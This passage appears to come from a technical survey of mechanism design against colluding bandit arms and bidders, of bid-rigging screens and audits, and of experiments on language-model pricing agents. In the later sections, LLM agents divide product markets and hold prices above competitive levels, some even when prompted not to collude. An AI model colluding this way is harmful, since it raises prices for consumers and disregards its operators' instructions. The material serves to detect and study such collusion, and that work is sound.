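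The second-price rule is vulnerable to this because the runner-up's report sets the price, yet the runner-up loses almost nothing by lowering it. When the second and third arms reported zero, they lost 0.42 between them and saved the first arm about 5,990. If the first arm could pass even a thousandth of that saving back to them, all three would be better off. Larger blocks increase the losing arms' loss, but that loss grows like $B$ while the winner's saving grows like $T$, so in a long game the winner can easily compensate them. Mao's guarantee for approximate equilibria doesn't rule out such a bargain, since it also covers only deviations by one arm at a time.

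Without side payments, the runner-up has no reason to help the winner. It earns slightly more by telling the truth, and because the principal holds only one auction, the winner cannot return the favour in a later one. The rule is therefore much safer against arms that can only watch one another than against those that can pay one another or share an owner.

Independent arms also limit what a ring can achieve. *Leveraging Collusion In Combinatorial Auctions* notes that a second-price auction for a single item always brings in at least the second-highest value among the bidders outside the ring. If the ring contains the overall winner, the best outsider sets the price. In the example, a third arm that stayed out of the bargain and reported 0.3 would still earn the principal about 3,000. So a buyer worried about a ring has reason to admit an independent supplier, even one that will never win.

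### Eliminating arms as evidence comes in

Many suppliers can't pay out more than they take in. The principal can adapt Braverman and colleagues' rule to such arms by removing the buffer $M$ and letting the winner pass on all its earnings until it has paid $Rw'$ in total. According to Ben Yahmed and colleagues, the principal then falls short of the second-highest mean by an amount of order $T^{2/3}$.

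The length of the learning phase explains the exponent. If the principal picks each arm $N$ times, random variation leaves an error of about $1/\sqrt{N}$ in its estimate of each mean. The principal can lose $T/\sqrt{N}$ over the rest of the game from an error of that size. It also gives up an amount proportional to $N$ in the rewards needed to keep the arms honest. The two losses balance when $N$ is about $T^{2/3}$, and each is then of order $T^{2/3}$.

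In their paper on debt-free reporting, Ben Yahmed and colleagues reduce the cost by letting the evidence decide how long to test each arm. Their rule, strategic successive elimination, works as follows:

1. The principal picks the remaining arms in turn and tracks each one's average payment.
2. After $n$ picks each, it drops any arm whose average is more than $2\sqrt{2\ln T/n}$ below the highest.
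3. When one arm is left, the principal picks it for the rest of the game. That arm must keep its average payment at or above the runner-up's average in the first phase, with some allowance for bad luck early on. If it fails, it forfeits its bonus and the game ends.
4. At the end, the principal pays bonuses in money. The winner gets back whatever it paid above the runner-up's average. An arm that the principal dropped gets $16\ln T$ divided by the gap between its average and the leader's, plus a refund of its last payment.

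Under this rule, an arm that withholds money looks worse, so the principal drops it sooner. With means of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 again and a million rounds, the principal drops an honest second arm after about 1,230 picks and pays it a bonus of about 737. If the arm keeps half the money from each pick, it lasts only about 307 picks and gets about 460 in total, 92 from what it kept and 368 as a bonus. If it keeps everything, it gets about 328 in total. A fixed learning phase has no such penalty, because the arm knows from the start how many picks it will get, so keeping arms honest takes larger rewards.

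The first phase takes under 3,000 rounds in this example. The bonuses for the two losing arms and the low payments from the third cost the principal about 1,200, or 0.2 per cent of the 600,000 it can hope for. Its actual revenue will vary by more than this, because it sets the price for a million rounds from about 1,230 observations of the second arm. If that arm earns either 0 or 1 each time, the price will typically be off by 0.014 in either direction, which comes to 14,000 over the game.

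Ben Yahmed and colleagues prove that honest reporting is a dominant strategy from every point in the game onwards, so it meets the stricter test that the equal-split strategy fails. With honest arms, the shortfall is of order $\log T$ divided by the gaps between the means, and at worst of order $\sqrt{KT \log T}$. Leaving out constants, the worst-case shortfall with three arms is about 6,400 after a million rounds, compared with 10,000 for $T^{2/3}$, and about 250,000 after a billion rounds, compared with a million. The improvement comes from dropping arms early. Paying in money instead of free rounds makes no difference, since the principal bears the cost either way.

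Suppliers need a good deal of trust in the buyer to accept this rule, because an honest winner passes on about 900,000 during the game and receives a refund of 300,000 only at the end. A supplier that has small reserves or doubts about the buyer might not take part.

It also has the same weakness as the earlier rule. Ben Yahmed and colleagues extend their guarantee to dishonest strategies, provided that the arms' total savings stay small, but they measure the principal's shortfall against the second-highest mean as the arms present it. If the second and third arms withhold everything, they lose about 490 between them, the price falls to zero, and the winner saves about 600,000. The arms' savings are small in this case too, so the shortfall is small by that measure even though the principal receives almost nothing.

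### Arms that gain from the pick itself

So far we have assumed that an arm cares only about the money it keeps. But a video maker who earns advertising income from every view also gains from being shown, and may willingly give their best just to be picked again.

Esmaeili and colleagues study arms of this kind, which value being picked as well as savings. At least one arm is honest, and each arm sees only its own rounds. Under these conditions, familiar bandit algorithms work well without an auction. ε-greedy usually picks the arm with the best average so far and tries a random arm in a small fraction of rounds. UCB ("upper confidence bound") adds to each arm's average a margin that shrinks as evidence accumulates, then picks the arm with the highest total. Both lead to an equilibrium in which the arms perform at essentially their highest level. If there are enough arms, no equilibrium has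 lower revenue. When nobody knows the top level of performance beforehand, Esmaeili and colleagues combine these algorithms with a second-price auction.

They also prove that the principal gets at least the mean of the best honest arm if the others stray from equilibrium. An honest arm gives similar protection under any selection rule whose regret stays low when payments react to the rule's picks, because the honest arm would have paid its full value every round. If a buyer with two outside suppliers can also do the work itself at a value of 0.5 a round, the bound for EXP3.P guarantees the buyer about 479,000 over a million rounds with 99 per cent probability, however the suppliers collude. The in-house option works like a minimum price, and the buyer doesn't need to persuade any supplier to be honest.

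Feng, Parkes and Xu (2020), in *The Intrinsic Robustness of Stochastic Bandits to Strategic Manipulation*, go further and assume that arms want only to be picked. Each arm can make its results look better than they are, within a fixed budget for the whole game. They study UCB, ε-greedy and Thompson sampling, which picks each arm with the probability that it is the best on the evidence so far. Under all three, the principal's regret is at most on the order of the budget or $K \ln T$, whichever is larger. They also show that this bound is tight. If each weak arm can inflate its results by a total of 1,000 over a million rounds, the principal loses at most an amount on that order.

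These arms have no use for money they hold back, so the principal can hope for the highest mean instead of the second-highest. The result does not help a buyer whose suppliers keep the money they hold back. Esmaeili and colleagues also point out that a higher payment really benefits the principal in their model, whereas in the model of Feng and colleagues it is only a deception.

The two papers reach favourable conclusions about algorithms that an arm interested only in savings could exploit. Before relying on either paper, a buyer should ask what a supplier gains from a contract on which it passes on everything, since a contractor that earns only its margin would gain nothing.

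### When values drift

Both second-price rules set the price early and keep it. Mao acknowledges that Braverman and colleagues' rule fails if the arms' distributions change over time. If the winner's mean falls from 0.9 to 0.5 halfway through the game of 10,000 rounds, the winner will stop paying 0.6. The principal then drops it after collecting about 3,000, and the rule gives the principal no way to make the other arms pay in the remaining 5,000 rounds. If the second arm's mean rises to 0.85 instead, the principal keeps charging 0.6 and never learns that it could charge more.

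A rule that learned continuously would avoid this, but it may be hard to keep truthful. Ben Yahmed and colleagues cite an argument from a similar setting that a truthful mechanism must separate the rounds in which it learns from those in which it uses what it has learned. An algorithm such as UCB does both at once, so they doubt that it can be adapted by adding bonuses.

Running the rule again from time to time, the obvious remedy, creates a repeated auction in which the arms can take turns winning. The simple version uses only about 14 rounds per run on reports and rewards, so ten runs of 1,000 rounds each would use only about 140 rounds this way, but the arms could divide the runs between them. Suppose two arms worth 0.9 and 0.6 alternate, with one winning each run while the other reports zero. The first then keeps 0.45 a round on average instead of 0.3, and the second keeps 0.3 instead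 of nothing.

The second-price format even helps the arms enforce the arrangement. When it is the weaker arm's turn, it can report 1. If the stronger arm keeps its promise, the weaker arm pays nothing. If the stronger arm breaks its promise and reports 0.9, it still doesn't win. The weaker arm loses 0.4 in a single round and walks away from the price of 0.9. Neither arm earns much from that run, so the stronger arm gains nothing by cheating.

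Arms that can't pay more than they earn can't use this device, but they can still retaliate in later runs. A stronger arm that wins out of turn keeps 0.3 a round for one run. If the other arm then stops cooperating, the stronger arm loses 0.15 a round in every later run and is worse off overall after more than two of them. A buyer therefore has to weigh how fast its suppliers' costs change against how many auctions it is willing to let them divide among themselves. Long contracts suit a market where costs are stable and suppliers watch one another closely. If costs change quickly, the buyer needs frequent auctions, along with a supplier outside the ring or an in-house option to set a floor on the price.

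### The rules compared

"Second-best" in the table means the second-highest mean among the arms.

| Rule | What it assumes | What the principal gets | Where it fails | If values drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-regret algorithms such as EXP3.P | Nothing about the payments | About what the best single arm would have paid | Arms can divide the rounds and pay almost nothing, unless one is honest | Still matches the best single arm, given the payments |
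| Simple second-price rule (Braverman and colleagues) | Arms know their means, can pay more than they earn, and pursue even tiny gains | Second-best, less a few rounds' income | The runner-up can understate its mean at almost no cost | Price stays fixed; rerunning the rule invites rotation |
| Revised second-price rule (Mao) | The principal can bound the slack $\varepsilon$ in advance | Second-best in every approximate equilibrium, or the best honest arm if that is higher | Needs hundreds of millions of rounds; a winner can compensate the runner-up | Same |
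| Strategic successive elimination (Ben Yahmed and colleagues) | Arms can't pay more than they earn, and trust the principal to pay bonuses at the end | Second-best, less an amount of order $\sqrt{KT\log T}$ | A winner can compensate the runner-up; large refunds fall due at the end | Price stays fixed after the first phase |
| UCB or ε-greedy (Esmaeili and colleagues) | Arms value picks as well as savings, and at least one is honest | Close to top performance in equilibrium, and otherwise at least the best honest arm's mean | Arms that care only about what they keep | Averages over the whole record respond slowly |
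| UCB, ε-greedy or Thompson sampling (Feng and colleagues) | Arms want only to be picked, and have a limited budget for inflating results | The highest mean, less an amount of the order of the budget or $K \ln T$ | Arms that withhold money, or budgets that grow in proportion to $T$ | Old evidence counts as much as new, so the response is slow |

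## Testing whether bidders or software agents are dividing a market

Suppose a buyer notices that two suppliers always split its contracts about equally and neither offers a discount. They may be colluding, or each may be the cheaper supplier for its half of the work. If software sets their prices, the programs may instead have learned badly. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, let an untrained small language model set prices in a simulated market. It charged far more than a monopolist would and earned only 13 per cent of the competitive profit.

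These explanations differ in what would happen if one supplier cut its price. Colluding suppliers would retaliate. A supplier that wins because its costs are lower does not rely on the threat of retaliation, and a badly trained program may not react to a rival at all. If the threat works, nobody cuts prices, so the retaliation never appears in bidding data and investigators have to look there for indirect signs of it. When the bidders are programs, investigators can force one to cut its price and see how the others respond.

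### When a minimum price lowers bids

In procurement the lowest bid wins, so colluding bidders try to keep bids high. Some public buyers reject bids below a minimum price because they worry that a contractor who bids very low will do poor work. *Collusion in Auctions with Constrained Bids* (Chassang and Ortner, 2019) shows that such a minimum can lower prices if the bidders are colluding, because it limits how low bids can fall in a price war.

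Suppose five firms can each do a job at a cost of 80 and the buyer will pay at most 100. They draw lots for each contract, and the winner charges 100, so each firm earns an average of 4 per auction. A firm that undercuts the chosen winner gains almost 20 once. If a price war then wipes out all later profit, and firms discount each later auction by a factor of 0.85, the cheating firm loses $4 \times 0.85/0.15$, or about 23. This is more than it gained, so the ring holds together.

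Now the buyer introduces a minimum price of 90. In a price war all five firms bid 90, so each still wins a fifth of the contracts and earns 2 per auction. Cheating now costs a firm only about 11, so the firms stop colluding and the price drops from 100 to 90. If the firms had been competing at 80, the same minimum would have raised the price.

Chassang and Ortner prove that when a minimum price is introduced, competition cannot explain a fall in the winning bids above it. If firms know each other's costs, the competitive winning bid is the second-lowest cost or the minimum price, whichever is higher, so the minimum has no effect on bids above it. If costs are private, a minimum can only raise those bids.

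They tested this on 10,533 auctions for public works in 14 cities in Ibaraki prefecture, Japan, between 2007 and 2016. Six of the cities introduced minimum prices in that time. In Tsuchiura, the city with the most detailed records, the minimum was between 75 and 85 per cent of the reserve price, which in procurement is the most the buyer will pay. Across all the cities, the auctions saved only 7.5 per cent relative to the reserve price. In the cities that introduced a minimum, winning bids above it fell significantly relative to winning bids in the other cities.

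News of the policy might also have attracted new bidders, which would lower prices even without collusion. In that case, bids should have fallen for both regular bidders and newcomers. Chassang and Ortner found that the change disproportionately affected firms that bid often, which were the most likely members of a ring.

If bids had not fallen, the firms could still have been colluding. With a discount factor of 0.95 instead of 0.85, cheating in the example would still cost 38 after the buyer introduced the minimum, so the ring would survive. Chassang and Ortner suggest setting the minimum at the lowest winning bid seen so far, which does not affect competing firms and can only weaken a ring.

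### Winning bids with no close rivals

Buyers can also look for suspicious gaps between bids. Chassang, Kawai and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Screens for Noncompetitive Bidding in Procurement Auctions*, found that winning bids in Japanese procurement tend to be isolated, with few losing bids close to them. A wide spread of bids does not explain this, since most bids in a histogram in NBER's *Collusion in Public Procurement* differ from the lowest by less than 5 per cent of the reserve price.

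A competing firm should not keep winning by a wide margin, because it could charge more. Suppose a firm wins 100 contracts at 90 each, and each costs it 80. Bidding 2 per cent more would have raised its profit per contract from 10 to 11.8, and its total profit too unless it lost at least 16 of the contracts. If no rival ever bid within 2 per cent of it, it would have lost none, and the higher bid would have raised its total profit whatever its costs were. An investigator therefore does not need to know those costs. Chassang and colleagues use this reasoning to show that extreme gaps between the winning bid and the next lowest are inconsistent with competition, whatever the firms know about one another.

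Several models of collusion predict the opposite pattern, in which the designated losers bid just above the winner so that the winner cannot raise its price. Kawai, Nakabayashi and Ortner (2024), in *The Value of Privacy in Cartels*, explain why a ring might prefer a gap between the winning and losing bids. They use court records from Kumatori, a Japanese town where local contractors took turns winning building contracts. In 2006, the town invited five of them to bid on a housing project with a reserve price of 657 million yen, about 17 times the size of their usual jobs. The project was so large that a contractor might have gained more by cheating to win it than by staying in the ring.

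The ring took the project plans away from the four designated losers, so they could not estimate the costs. On the day of the auction, a go-between showed each of them a slip of paper with a figure above 700 million yen, but did not tell them what the chosen winner would bid. The winner bid 630 million yen, and the others bid between 705 and 723 million.

If the losers had known the winning bid, any of them could have taken the contract with a bid of 629 million. A bidder who cheated without knowing it and bid 690 million would have lost, and the ring would have caught them because the town published all the bids. In a model that Kawai and colleagues fitted to the ring's bids, unpredictable variation in the winning bid raises profits by as much as 56 per cent. This stops working if the buyer publishes only the winning bid, because the ring then can't detect a cheat who guesses wrong.

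This was an ordinary cartel whose members talked, so it does not show that bidders who don't communicate would leave such gaps. A gap also does not show how a ring divides the work. Firms may appear to take turns because a contractor that has just won a job is busy and bids high on the next one. Kawai, Nakabayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Using Bid Rotation and Incumbency to Detect Collusion*, distinguish this from collusive rotation by looking only at auctions in which the lowest bids were very close. If firms are competing, the winner of such an auction is largely a matter of chance, so narrow winners and narrow losers should have about the same amount of unfinished work on average. If the narrow winners consistently have less, the firms were probably following a rotation.

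Firms can learn to pass these tests. Kawai and Nakabayashi tracked firms after an intervention and found that their bids no longer failed a test for bid-rigging. The evidence suggested that the firms were still colluding but had begun to hide it.

### Auditing a seller's regret

*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) proposes that regulators check the records of sellers that use pricing algorithms. Earlier sections discussed the buyer's regret, but here regret is how much more a seller could have earned with different prices. A competing seller responds to the market about as well as it can, so its regret should be low. A colluding seller's regret should be higher because it repeatedly passes up the profit from undercutting its rivals.

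Ordinary regret compares a seller's profit only with what the best single price would have earned, so it can miss collusion that occurs in only some rounds. Suppose a seller has a cost of 2 and can charge 6, 9 or 10. All customers buy from the cheaper of two sellers, splitting equally if the prices are the same. The rival charges 10 in half the rounds and 7 in the other half. The seller charges 10 when the rival charges 10, and 6 when the rival charges 7.

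| Seller's price | Profit when the rival charges 10 | Profit when the rival charges 7 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 10 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Always 9 | 7 | 0 | 3.5 |
| Always 6 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 10 or 6, as described | 4 | 4 | 4 |

No single price would have earned more than 4, so ordinary regret is zero, even though the two sellers share the market at the highest price half the time. Calibrated regret measures, for each price the seller used, how much more it would have earned by replacing that price with another one every time. If the seller had replaced 10 with 9 and still charged 6 in the other rounds, it would have averaged 5.5, so its calibrated regret is 1.5 per round.

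In general, let $\pi_t$ be the distribution from which the seller draws its price in round $t$, and let $u_t(p)$ be its profit at price $p$. Calibrated regret is

$$\max_{\sigma}\; \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} E_{p \sim \pi_t}\big[u_t(\sigma(p)) - u_t(p)\big]$$

where the replacement rule $\sigma$ assigns a price to every price the seller might have used. Ordinary regret allows only rules that assign the same price throughout.

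In the example, the seller knew when its rival would charge 10. Hartline and colleagues prove that a test based on ordinary regret can fail even without such information. They study mean-based algorithms, which mostly choose whatever has earned the most so far. A rival can steer such an algorithm into charging high prices for a substantial fraction of the rounds. Both sellers then profit, and neither has ordinary regret in the long run. But they cannot both have vanishing calibrated regret at such prices, so at least one fails the audit.

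The record shows what a seller sold at the price it charged, but the auditor also needs to know what it would have sold at other prices. The auditor can estimate this from the record if the seller's algorithm chooses prices at random and sometimes tries each one. An earlier version of the audit required every seller to choose prices this way. The 2025 version lets a seller avoid some prices, but assumes the highest regret consistent with its record.

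Sellers that set prices badly can fail the audit without colluding. A colluding seller can also pass by appearing to have high costs, because a high price looks reasonable if the product is expensive to make. In the simulations, the audit found high regret in colluding algorithms when the auditor had a narrow range for their costs, but not when the range extended far above the true cost. The audit also needs a lot of data, so it suits online markets better than a few hundred building contracts.

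The audit would not work in the strategic-arms game because a payment there cannot affect the current pick. An arm that never pays therefore has no calibrated regret, even if only the threat of retaliation stops it from competing for later rounds. The audit is useful where a bid or price affects the current sale.

### Language models that divided two markets

*Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (Lin, Ojha and colleagues, 2024) reported the first case of language models dividing product markets without communicating. Two firms sold the same two products, and each firm's language model decided how much of each to make. The price of a product was 100 minus half the total quantity. Each firm could make one product for 40 a unit and the other for 50. The models had access to recent results and could leave notes for themselves, but could not send messages. They were not told that the game would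 end after 50 rounds.

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the original experiments with GPT-4o and GPT-3.5, each firm specialised almost completely in its cheaper product in all ten runs with unequal costs. A later version of the study added newer models. In one run with GPT-4.1, the firms divided the products completely, and consumers got about 73 per cent of the benefit they would have had under competition.

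The difference in costs explains only part of this division. Under competition, the firm with the lower cost would sell 46.7 units of a product and its rival 26.7, giving the lower-cost firm 64 per cent of sales. When Lin and colleagues changed the costs to 49 and 50, that competitive share fell to about 51 per cent, but a pair of agents still divided the markets.

Firms never returned to a market they had left, although they could have profited from returning. If one firm sells the monopoly quantity of 60, a rival with a cost of 50 could sell 20 units at a price of 60 and earn 200 per round. Lin and colleagues infer that the models expected retaliation. But the researchers did not force a firm to return to see how its rival would respond, so the models may just have been following their own earlier notes.

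Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues ran the same kind of market 90 times with newer models from OpenAI, xAI and Google. They graded each run by how far specialisation and market concentration exceeded the competitive level. Half the runs fell into the most severe category, and another 21 per cent into the next. Pairs of different models divided the markets about as much as pairs of the same model. When the prompt included a ban on collusion, 44 per cent of runs were still severe. These grades, too, measure the outcome and not how a firm would respond if a rival broke the arrangement.

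Language models have also coordinated in double auctions, where both buyers and sellers name prices. Tran and Yu cite 2025 experiments by Agrawal and colleagues, but point out that most evidence on such agents measures only outcomes.

### Mixed agents and larger groups

Most of these experiments used two identical or similar agents. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) varied both the number of agents and the differences between them. Their main experiments used a 32-billion-parameter version of the open model DeepSeek-R1. Each agent acted as a seller with a cost of $1 and set prices for up to 1,000 rounds. They ran each condition ten times.

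Two agents instructed to value future profits charged an average of $1.80, or 22 per cent above the competitive price of $1.47. The gap fell to 10 per cent when one agent valued only the current round's profit, and to 7 per cent when one had no access to its rival's past prices. A language model and a Q-learning algorithm, which learns the value of each action by trial and error, charged only 2 to 8 per cent above the competitive price. But a large and a small version of the same language model charged 21 per cent above it. The larger model kept its price fairly steady, and the smaller one learned to follow it.

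The reported price increase was 36 per cent with three agents, 11 per cent with four and 3 per cent with five. These figures understate how much collusion remained, because the baseline for every group is the competitive price for two sellers, and in the same demand model the competitive price falls as more sellers join. The last two columns use the competitive price for the actual number of sellers.

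| Sellers | Price reached | Above the two-seller benchmark | Competitive price for this number | Above that price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1.80 | 22% | $1.47 | 22% |
| 3 | $2.00 | 36% | $1.37 | 46% |
| 4 | $1.63 | 11% | $1.33 | 23% |
| 5 | $1.51 | 3% | $1.31 | 15% |

Adding sellers beyond three weakens the effect further, and groups of five never settled on stable prices. But even with five agents, the price did not come close to the competitive level. The figure for five is the lowest price any of them charged in the last round, averaged over the runs, so their typical price was higher.

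Keppo and colleagues repeated some of the experiments with GPT-5-mini. Two patient agents charged 57 per cent more than the competitive price, while two short-sighted ones charged 29 per cent less, barely above cost. A short-sighted seller should have settled on the competitive price, so this model priced badly even without an incentive to collude. Telling the patient agents to avoid collusion also lowered their prices to 29 per cent below the competitive level. The written ban that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues used did not stop the same model from dividing product markets, so an instruction that works in one setting may fail in another.

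Keppo and colleagues argue that prices matter because high prices harm consumers whatever the agents are thinking. They also consider outcomes the only practical measure, because people can see so little of a language model's workings. But a buyer deciding what to do about high prices needs to know the cause, because breaking up a punishment scheme won't help if the sellers are just following a bad pricing rule.

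### Does anyone punish a price cut?

Tran and Yu designed a test that works without looking inside the model. They made an exact copy of a simulated market partway through, including the agents' histories and the random numbers to come. In the copy, they forced one agent to cut its price for one period, then let both markets continue. Apart from some noise in running the models, any later difference between the two markets came from the forced cut.

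Suppose both firms charge 1.81 and the forced price is 1.63. If the rival charges 1.63 in the copy but 1.81 in the original, it has matched the full cut, so its response is 1. A rival that maximises only its current profit would also lower its price, by between 0.29 and 0.44 of the cut. Tran and Yu therefore count a response as punishment only if it exceeds this baseline and the cut is unprofitable.

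They trained copies of a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, against different opponents and then let each trained agent play against itself.

| Agent | Price against a copy of itself | Response to a cut | Did cutting pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained against itself | About competitive | 0 | No clear effect |
| Trained against a rival that copied its last price | Twice the cost | 0 | Yes |
| Trained against a rival that kept undercutting | Twice the cost | 1.00 | No, in four of nine runs |
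| Q-learning algorithms | Well above competitive | 1.3 | No |

The two agents that charged twice their cost earned almost the same profit, about 1.5 times the competitive level. An outside observer could not have told them apart. One had learned to avoid price cuts as if they would bring retaliation, but it never retaliated itself, so a firm could have undercut a copy of it without being punished. The other had learned to match price cuts, which made undercutting unprofitable.

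The second agent's threat was weak, because price cuts of up to 5 per cent were profitable even though it matched them, while cuts of 20 per cent lost money. A full price war would have deterred undercutting during training, but the agents almost never tried one and so never learned to respond that way. When Tran and Yu replaced one in ten of the agents' responses to undercutting with a price war, the agents learned to use it, though most did so only in situations like those in training.

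Three of Keppo and colleagues' agents also settled on $2.00, exactly twice their cost. This is the monopoly price for three sellers, but it is also a round number that an agent might choose without any threat of retaliation. The agents often mentioned avoiding price wars, but this does not show that such a threat kept the price up, because Tran and Yu found that most agents that wrote about price wars never started one.

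Correlations between prices can also mislead. When a firm's price followed its rival's previous price, earlier work on language-model agents treated this as a sign of punishment. Tran and Yu found the same pattern in an agent whose objective covered only the current period, and which therefore had no reason to punish.

Of the nine untrained pricing agents tested, only GPT-5.2 punished price cuts, matching them almost exactly. It reached cartel-like prices in two of eight sessions, so an agent that can enforce collusion does not always achieve it.

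The test also identified a case in which algorithms had learned poorly. In a simulated financial market, Q-learning algorithms traded so cautiously that the outcome was 86 per cent of the way from competition to a cartel. But when Tran and Yu forced one algorithm to trade more aggressively, its rival did not react and it earned more. Random price movements had made large orders look worse than they were, so the algorithms had stopped trying them.

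### Collusion or a bottleneck in the grid?

Sellers can also charge high prices because buyers have no alternative. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou (2026), in *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets*, tried to distinguish this market power from collusion. They simulated four power generators whose algorithms learned to bid over 100,000 rounds. Each generator could see its own results and the prices across the grid, but not the other bids.

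They varied demand, the differences between the generators' costs, and whether power lines limited the flow of electricity. Prices rose much further above the competitive level when the lines limited the flow. They selected three suspicious cases from 18 combinations for closer testing, all with limited power lines.

First, they forced one generator to maximise its immediate profit and watched the others. In two cases with low demand, rivals lowered their bids, the generator's profit fell, and the bids later recovered. In one of these cases, only two of the three rivals retaliated, but that was enough to reduce the generator's profit. In the third case, with medium demand, the rivals barely reacted and the generator kept its gain.

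Next, they retrained the agents with almost no memory or concern for the future. They expected this to lower bids if the agents had been colluding, but bids did not fall consistently. When they forced another deviation, however, the agents no longer retaliated in the low-demand cases. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou count this as evidence of collusion, and it is reasonable evidence that the punishment was collusive. But high bids survived without the punishment, so it cannot have been the only thing keeping prices up.

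Finally, they let the generators take turns switching to their most profitable bid. In the low-demand cases, the first generators to switch gained initially, but profits then generally fell below their original level. The medium-demand case did not show this pattern. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou conclude that its high prices came from market power, while the low-demand cases were consistent with a mixture of market power and tacit collusion. They deliberately chose suspicious cases, so the two-out-of-three result can't be used to estimate how common collusion would be.

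### A testing procedure

These experiments suggest a procedure for anyone who can run the agents in a simulation:

1. **Compute the competitive benchmark.** Use the actual number of sellers and their costs, and work out the shares as well as the prices. For strategic arms, the benchmark is the second-highest mean.
2. **Copy the market and force one agent to deviate.** Make a seller cut its price, or make an arm pay more. Try small and large changes, and both brief and lasting ones.
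3. **Measure the response.** Compare the copy with the original, and compare the rivals' response with that of an agent that only maximises its current profit. Then check whether the agent that deviated gained or lost overall.
4. **Remove memory or patience.** Train or run the agents again without their records of past rounds, or tell them to care only about the present. Then force the same deviation.
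5. **Repeat the test.** Use new random numbers and a different currency unit, since a real equilibrium does not depend on whether prices are in dollars or cents. Include agents with instructions to punish, to check that the test can detect punishment, and agents that cannot collude, to check for false alarms.

| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Prices and shares match the benchmark | Competition, even if the shares are stable |
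| Rivals retaliate and the deviation loses money | Enforced collusion |
| Rivals retaliate but the deviation still pays | A threat too weak to hold the arrangement together |
| Rivals do not react and the deviation pays | Bad learning, or agents that fear a punishment nobody would carry out |
| Rivals do not react and the deviation does not pay | Market power, if prices are high because buyers have few alternatives |
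| Retaliation disappears without memory or patience, but high prices remain | Collusion combined with another cause, such as market power |
| Prices change when only the currency unit changes | A fixed pricing rule or a reaction to particular numbers |

A forced deviation has to last long enough to provoke a response. Tran and Yu acknowledge that their one-period test could miss agents that punish only large or persistent cheating. Braverman and colleagues' equal-split strategy is an extreme example, since an arm can fall hundreds of thousands of picks behind in a million-round game before it retaliates. In a thousand-round test, a tester would see only the small payments that balance the shares. A tester who can copy the game could instead start from a record in which one arm is already almost far enough behind to retaliate.

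The size of an arm's response also helps show whether it is colluding. A competing arm that loses picks may also pay more, but only as much as the extra picks are worth to it. An arm that pays its full value round after round keeps nothing, which makes sense only as a punishment or a mistake.

Buyers cannot copy a market of human suppliers, or of software they do not control, but they can change a rule in some districts and compare bids there with bids in similar districts where the rule stayed the same. Chassang and Ortner made this kind of comparison using Japanese cities that introduced minimum prices.
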